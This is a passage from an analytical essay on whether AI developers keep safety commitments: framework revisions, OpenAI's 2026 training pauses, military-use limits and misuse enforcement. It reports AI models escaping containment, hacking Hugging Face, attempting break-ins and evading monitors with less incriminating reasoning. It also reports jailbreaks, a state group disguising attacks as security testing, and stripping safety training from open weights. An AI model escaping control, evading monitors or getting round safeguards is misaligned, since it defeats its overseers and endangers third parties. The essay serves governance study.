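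The other features were mostly weak. Reciprocity was nearly absent, because no company's promise depended on whether its rivals kept theirs. Breaking a promise carried little stigma, since few customers know what the promises contain. The number of people who could break a promise varied. A few executives decide whether to publish a report or hire an auditor, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. The promise to secure the weights therefore resembles the rules on prisoners of war more than the ban on gas.

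The December deadlines will offer a clearer test, because the companies set them in advance. Hiring an auditor and announcing a roadmap are easy to do and easy for outsiders to see, so most of the six will probably do both on time or nearly so. Minimum internal standards are harder for outsiders to see, and a company could keep that promise by writing down what it already does. The accord sets no deadline for its most demanding promise, which is to fix what the auditors find even when that delays a release.

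## Company promises to stop or hold back

A frontier developer would sacrifice the most by keeping a promise to stop training a model, or to withhold it from customers, if the model is too dangerous. The Seoul signatories made a version of this promise in 2024. A company that keeps it loses sales and perhaps its lead, and a rival that carries on may gain both. Keeping the promise is therefore more like giving up submarines, a valuable weapon, than giving up expanding bullets.

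Companies say in their safety frameworks when they would stop. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each rewrote its framework so that its restraint depends partly on what rivals do.

### What the three companies first promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

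OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which rated each model's dangers from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was more flexible. If a model came close to a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take additional measures.

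| Company | First promise | Later wording on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold development or release, or take additional measures, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: its own use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no release above "medium" and no further development above "high", after safeguards | April 2025: it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
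| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready | February 2026: it promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors |

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic kept its original promise through several revisions. In October 2024 it described the promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A footnote in that version already included an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would then acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate.

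Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made dependence on rivals part of the main text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list contains the demanding standards, such as a strong argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model in two situations:

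- Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. A company would give up the most by stopping in such a race, and Anthropic wrote the revision with that situation in mind. It argues that total risk depends on all developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but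 thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument has some force, but every developer can use it, including careless ones. It also fits what Coe and Vaynman's model would predict. A developer that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do accepts all the disadvantages of stopping and gets no restraint from rivals in return, so it has little reason to keep the promise once those disadvantages become large.

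Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, and parts of it do. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally if they pose significant extra risks, and always cover any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must approve the report. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a danger than before but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it.

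Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional from the start but had not, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The 2024 footnote weakens this objection slightly, since the older promise was never quite unconditional, but few readers would have thought the footnote was the main point.

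Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a "living document". It changed the policy openly, which is closer to leaving a treaty than to cheating on one. However, the policy allows Anthropic to publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and the version of 8 July still has the appendix on competitors. Anthropic's web page offers marked-up copies showing the changes in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, perhaps because the company had rewritten so much of the text.

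### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced its own clause in April 2025 as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

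- It judges that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It says publicly that it is doing so.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's appendix about a careless competitor, and using the clause without announcing the change would be a violation. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the first condition. Rivals also affect its ordinary decisions, because its internal safety group considers, among other factors, the risk that other developers' models already pose when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A careless release elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI less cautious even if it never invokes the clause.

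OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, its most dangerous model to date. It may have had no occasion to, since the clause applies only after a rival has released a comparable system.

### Reciprocity or permission

Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has done so resemble the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, under which many states promised only not to use gas first. Those states were threatening to retaliate against an enemy that used gas. But when a developer lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, the rival loses at most the commercial advantage it gained by lowering its own, and most of the added danger falls on the public.

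That commercial loss could still deter a rival that cut corners to get ahead. But OpenAI justifies its clause, which appears under the heading "Marginal risk", on the grounds that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when a dangerous system is already available elsewhere. That reasoning would justify lowering the safeguards even if doing so had no effect on the rival's behaviour.

If many developers reason this way, their small additions can add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose one careless release creates a 5% chance of a disaster each year, and nine other developers relax their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point each. Each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they nearly double the risk, to 9.5%. OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but every developer still measures itself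 against the least careful one.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes closer to reciprocity, because Anthropic would respond to their restraint with its own. But the promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful and Anthropic has strong evidence of that. If there were five competitors and each had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, independently of the others, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. To hold Anthropic to the promise, a developer and all the other relevant competitors would first have to open themselves to scrutiny.

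### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a developer will sometimes stop anyway. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards and would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

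On 18 August OpenAI also disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the stop to the early evidence about Astra and the hack of Hugging Face by another of the company's models. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller jobs were still on hold.

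OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It did report that monitoring its models for unauthorised behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as the models use. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Unlike a two-week pause, these burdens are ongoing.

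The episode also shows how much control OpenAI had over applying its own commitment. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level needs extra safeguards but not necessarily a halt. While Astra's status was uncertain, OpenAI continued to develop it under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and also declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

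In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI was therefore deciding what counted as adequate for critical models while it was developing one, and a release depended on the decision.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Some of its test results were reassuring. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face hack, the previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A more cautious company might have delayed the release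 because of these results.

### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI stopped again less than three weeks later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and that the company's means of shutting it down failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and signed the White House accord during the pause.

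OpenAI also tightened its rules. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as an aspiration. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced full safety cases, cut frontier training off from the live internet, and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

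Both pauses involved enough sacrifice to count as more than publicity, but neither tested the hardest part of the promise. OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, which it had selfish reasons to repair, since a model that breaks out of its test environment can damage the company's infrastructure and expose it to lawsuits. One pause lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, too short for a rival to gain much. A developer that stopped for six months while a competitor overtook it would provide much stronger evidence.

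OpenAI may also have lost less by pausing in September than it would have in a month with lower demand. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier. OpenAI may therefore have been able to use some of the chips freed by the pause in training to serve paying customers. This does not explain why it stopped on the day a model escaped.

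### Who could confirm the pauses

Outsiders could confirm the Hugging Face hack because Hugging Face was the victim, but they had no comparable way to check the pauses. The public learned of the August pause only when OpenAI described it, and nobody outside the company could see which training runs had stopped. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) attributes even its explanation of the pause's purpose to OpenAI.

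Employees could have contradicted a false account, and they do talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many staff no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released, and some people think companies should stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. A company that announced a pause and secretly carried on would need hundreds of such employees to keep quiet.

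However, the sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason to speak to a reporter than others do. Their accounts show serious disagreement inside both companies, but not how widespread it is. Leaks are also better evidence that staff are alarmed than that a particular run crossed a particular threshold.

Anthropic's evidence of restraint is thinner than OpenAI's. A spokesperson told Mills that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to allow more security work on a recent model. No promise that outsiders could check required those delays.

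### Holding a model back without stopping

Both companies are debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. This would satisfy a promise not to release them, and a casual observer might take it for restraint. But a company could still use such a model to write code, make discoveries and build the model's successor. Mills notes that it could even sell some of the results through products for business and science. A company therefore gives up much less by withholding a model than by not training it.

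Keeping a model internal also moves the danger to where outsiders can see least. The model that hacked Hugging Face and the one that escaped in September were both unreleased. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. Its policy requires it to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days after it determines that the model poses significant extra risks. This tells most outsiders more than they would otherwise learn, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion.

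### Slowing down together

If stopping alone is too risky for any developer, the obvious remedy is for several to stop at once. By September 2026, company leaders were discussing this openly. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a meeting about the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement might be hard to reach. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He acknowledged that developers "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for binding ones.

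Other proposals would add inspection to companies' promises. Rubio-Licht describes a plan by Dario Amodei to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could verify whether a company was keeping its commitments. Elon Musk suggested that American developers and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models before release. His proposal would raise the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because a rival that tests a model closely enough to judge its dangers may learn how to copy its strengths.

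None of these ideas had led to an agreement to slow down by early December. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed collective action by developers combined with government measures to change their incentives, but left concrete proposals for later.

The parties to a slowdown would also have to agree on what to measure. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but companies under a cap on it could still build more capable models by improving their training methods. A limit on capability would address the danger more directly, but someone with access to the models would have to test them.

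### The promise and the five features

The table separates the promise about training from the promise about release, because outsiders can see a release but usually not a training run. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Feature | Not releasing a dangerous model | Not training one |
|---|---|---|
| Low value of what is banned | No, though the company can still use the model itself | No; the company also gives up progress |
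| Stigma | Some, mainly among staff and close observers | Some, but only if word gets out |
| Visible and attributable violations | The release is visible, but the danger may not be | Rarely visible without a leak |
| Reciprocity | Weak; rivals' carelessness excuses more than it punishes | Weak, and harder to organise because rivals cannot see each other's training |
| Clear rule that few people can break | Few people decide, but the thresholds are vague | The same |

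The promise's main strength is that it depends on only a few people. At OpenAI, senior leaders make the final decision after hearing from the internal safety group, and at Anthropic the chief executive decides together with the officer responsible for the policy. Staff cannot start a frontier training run by accident, the way a lost military crew might break a weapons ban. If the heads of a few companies wanted to stop, they could probably make their own staff comply.

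AI companies have no line as simple as "no gas" to agree on. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. One of OpenAI's critical thresholds is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires progress to double in speed and OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase, so a model could cross the first well before the second. Because the thresholds differ and each company judges its own models, a rival that objected would have trouble showing that anyone had broken a rule.

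Legal penalties do little to make up for this. California's fine for breaking a published framework gives a developer a reason to leave out promises it might not keep. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets the new laws, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a promise to halt development as part of the framework that the law enforces.

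Developers outside the bargain are another difficulty, especially those that publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and its maker cannot recall it. Lehane expects these open models to get closer to today's frontier. OpenAI had already warned in April that advanced hacking capabilities were unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. A single open release could give OpenAI grounds to use its clause, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. The promise to stop could then lapse at both companies even though neither had broken it.

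## Companies' limits on how their AI is used

A developer that releases a model can still limit who uses it and for what. It can refuse some kinds of business, such as work on weapons, or it can sell the model and forbid customers to use it in certain ways. A company's leaders can keep the first kind of limit by turning down contracts. The second kind depends on customers obeying it, and the most popular models have hundreds of millions of users.

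### Google's pledge against weapons

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a note by the American privacy group EPIC, Google did not renew the contract and adopted a set of AI principles in response to the outcry.

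Google's principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Its ban on weapons covered technologies mainly meant or used to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Google also ruled out technologies "that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025). It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

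Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the old page. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and principles of human rights. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". A breach of the new wording would also be much harder to prove, since an outsider might catch Google selling a weapon but could hardly show that its due diligence had fallen short.

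Amazon and Microsoft had never made such a pledge, and OpenAI had dropped its own ban a year earlier. In 2018 Google's head of cloud computing reportedly told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, whereas a contract Google signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million. Staff also seemed to have less influence than in 2018. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel.

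Google referred reporters to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead AI development. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google dropped the promise weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political motive but does not show that the government asked for the change.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

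Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words without drawing attention to the change, though it kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. The military ban formally applied to customers, but it also kept OpenAI from selling to armed forces.

OpenAI said that some national security work fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. The government had made no public threat before the change, which came a year before Trump returned to office. OpenAI most likely made the change because it wanted business that its own rule forbade.

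In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on anti-drone systems. By July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". OpenAI still banned such work eighteen months before its contract.

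### Facial recognition for police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, three companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days:

- On 8 June IBM told Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software".
- On 10 June Amazon announced a "one-year moratorium" on police use of its software.
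- On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a national law "grounded in human rights".

Public protest was the immediate reason the companies stopped selling to police. Their products had also embarrassed them. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems, including those of IBM and Microsoft, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women but for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Ending police sales also seems to have cost the companies little revenue.

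Two of the pauses lasted well beyond the protests. Amazon extended its own indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM had ruled out only "general purpose" facial recognition software. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £55 million for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching, and argued that this system was not general purpose.

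American police could still buy facial recognition from other suppliers, such as Clearview AI. The pauses therefore resemble the ban on expanding bullets. In both cases, those who gave something up had little need for it, and a substitute remained available.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted to sell its AI to the armed forces and prohibited only two uses. When the Pentagon would not accept those terms, Anthropic refused to sell.

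American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

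In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for that kind of warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

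On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in her order that these threats were contradictory, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

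The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If so, the limits restricted the military little at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who should set them. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The Pentagon had some grounds for this worry, since one of its officials said that Anthropic's leaders had spoken of commanders calling the company in real time to ask for an exception.

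Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, but he refused the department's request, saying that the company could not agree "in good conscience". On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei pointed out that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

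Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts with opposite results.

| Government measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement law | Lin struck it down on 27 August 2026 |
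| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | An appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic hostile wrote to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

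That concern seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A model could still refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before use and could look for such refusals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

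The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of that work had already left, Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, expected the rest to follow within weeks. Lin, however, cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

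### A promise kept at a price

Google and OpenAI dropped their limits when military business became attractive, without being publicly threatened. Anthropic kept its two limits under an open threat. It told the court that the government's measures, if reinstated, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits is therefore a better test of whether a company will keep a costly promise than OpenAI's pauses in training, which lasted days or weeks.

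It is less certain how much Anthropic lost overall by refusing. Government lawyers argued that its valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin replied that her earlier injunction had protected the company from most of the harm. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some goodwill with customers and recruits, though no one has measured this.

Anthropic did not treat all its promises this way. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that loosened its promise to pause took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The limits on military use may have been harder to abandon because they were narrow and easy to recognise. Amodei would have had to sign a contract without them while the press and his own staff watched. The promise to pause depended on judgements about danger and about rivals, so the company could perhaps revise it with less embarrassment. Anthropic also argued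 that pausing alone might make the world less safe, and it had no similar argument for permitting mass surveillance.

### Does a refusal matter if a rival accepts?

Critics of such refusals argue that they change nothing because the customer goes elsewhere, as the Pentagon quickly did. Google and xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" clause and removed some restrictions from their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reports in *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies by 1 May.

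Replacing Claude still took time. Hegseth allowed six months, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March that American forces were using Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite his ban. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon some inconvenience but gave it no lasting reason to accept the two limits.

A defender can reply that when one company publicly refuses, other companies have to explain their own terms. Rivals' statements are good evidence of this. Staff at competing developers signed open letters in support of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he would seek the same two limits, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI asked the government to offer its terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also published its own red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes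 automated decisions. Without the dispute, OpenAI might never have had to explain its limits in such detail.

There is less evidence that the refusal changed what rivals allow. Glover's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether OpenAI's limits hold under existing laws and policies. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the contract allows any use the government considers legal.

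One contract document that the Pentagon released describes models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February agreement, so outsiders cannot check how the red lines work. They know even less about Google and xAI, whose classified agreements the government had not released by September.

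Governments spoke and voted for the mine ban until shortly before they left it, so companies' published red lines should also be read with caution. The dispute may also discourage other companies from setting similar limits, because they now know that the government may try to cut them off from every military contractor.

### How developers look for forbidden use

After a company sells access to a model, it has to find out what customers do with it. Lin's order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers score conversations for signs of forbidden use while people use the model, and can sometimes intervene. Finally, customers agree to a usage policy, and Anthropic can close the accounts of those who break it.

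Other developers use similar methods. Staff or further automated checks examine suspicious accounts, since a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to a harmful project. Violations are hard to police because they are rare. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 breaks the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would find 950 violations and miss 50. It would also flag about 100,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't simply ban everyone its classifier flags.

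An AI user's purpose is as hard to judge as the purpose of the work in the Soviet laboratories was. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The hackers split the work into small tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

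OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports of misuse like this one. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported shutting down more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. The reports show that the companies enforce their rules at least some of the time, but not what share of misuse they catch, because nobody knows how much they miss and each company chooses which cases to publish.

### What tests of enforcement show

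Outsiders can test a model's refusals directly, which makes this part of enforcement easier to check than most safety promises. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, meaning techniques that get past safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. But they had become harder to find. For requests about biological weapons, the institute's experts took about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

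In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack one of its classifier systems by trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a single universal jailbreak. The safeguards therefore stopped most people who tried to break the rule, but a determined expert could still do it. Both the safeguards and the tools for attacking them have changed since then.

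Enforcement also depends on whether a company wants to enforce its rules. In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic images of real people. The violations were easy to see because Grok posted many of the images publicly, but xAI tightened its controls only after an international outcry.

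### Customers and copies out of sight

The public has more reason to worry about the Pentagon's use of AI than about any other customer's, and Anthropic could see almost nothing of that use. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or read the requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technologically. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Such use would not necessarily have breached the policy, which did not forbid people to use Claude when choosing targets.

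OpenAI considers its own limits more enforceable than Anthropic's. It provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, keeps its own safety systems running, and involves staff with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI can detect violations in a way that Anthropic could not. But those employees could not freely tell the public about a violation, so any penalty would depend on OpenAI being willing to confront a large customer in private.

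Developers have the least control over models whose weights anyone can download. Users run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor conversations or close accounts. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because users can undo the training. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

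Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Journalists learned of it only because the researchers had published a paper. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it, so the prohibition restricted only users who cared about Meta's terms. Days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

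### How the two kinds of limit compare

Morrow found that compliance with the laws of war was worse where any soldier could break them than where commanders controlled the means of breaking them. Refusing a kind of business is like the rule on gas, because a few executives decide. A usage policy is more like the rule on prisoners, because any user can break it. The table rates both kinds of limit on the five features, using judgements based on the cases above.

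| Feature | Refusing a kind of business | Forbidding customers a use |
|---|---|---|
| Low value of what is banned | Strong for police facial recognition, weak for defence work | Weak: the customers most likely to break the rule want the forbidden use |
| Stigma | Moderate: protest can start a refusal but may not sustain it | Weak for anonymous users, moderate for a developer whose model makes the news |
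| Visible and attributable violations | Moderate: contracts often come to light, but their terms may not | Moderate for models the developer runs, very weak for downloaded ones |
| Reciprocity | Weak: rivals take the business | Very weak: users gain nothing from each other's restraint |
| Clear rule that few people can break | Strong on numbers, mixed on clarity | Weak: anyone with access can try |

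The ratings for customers leave out an advantage that few weapons bans have. A developer that runs its own model can build the rule into the product and withdraw a violator's access without waiting for other parties to agree. A hosted model is somewhat like a central gas depot whose keeper checks each request before releasing anything. The developer's checks sometimes fail, but the seven hours of expert work needed to get past them is a real obstacle for most people. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control, because anyone can then run their own copy of the model.

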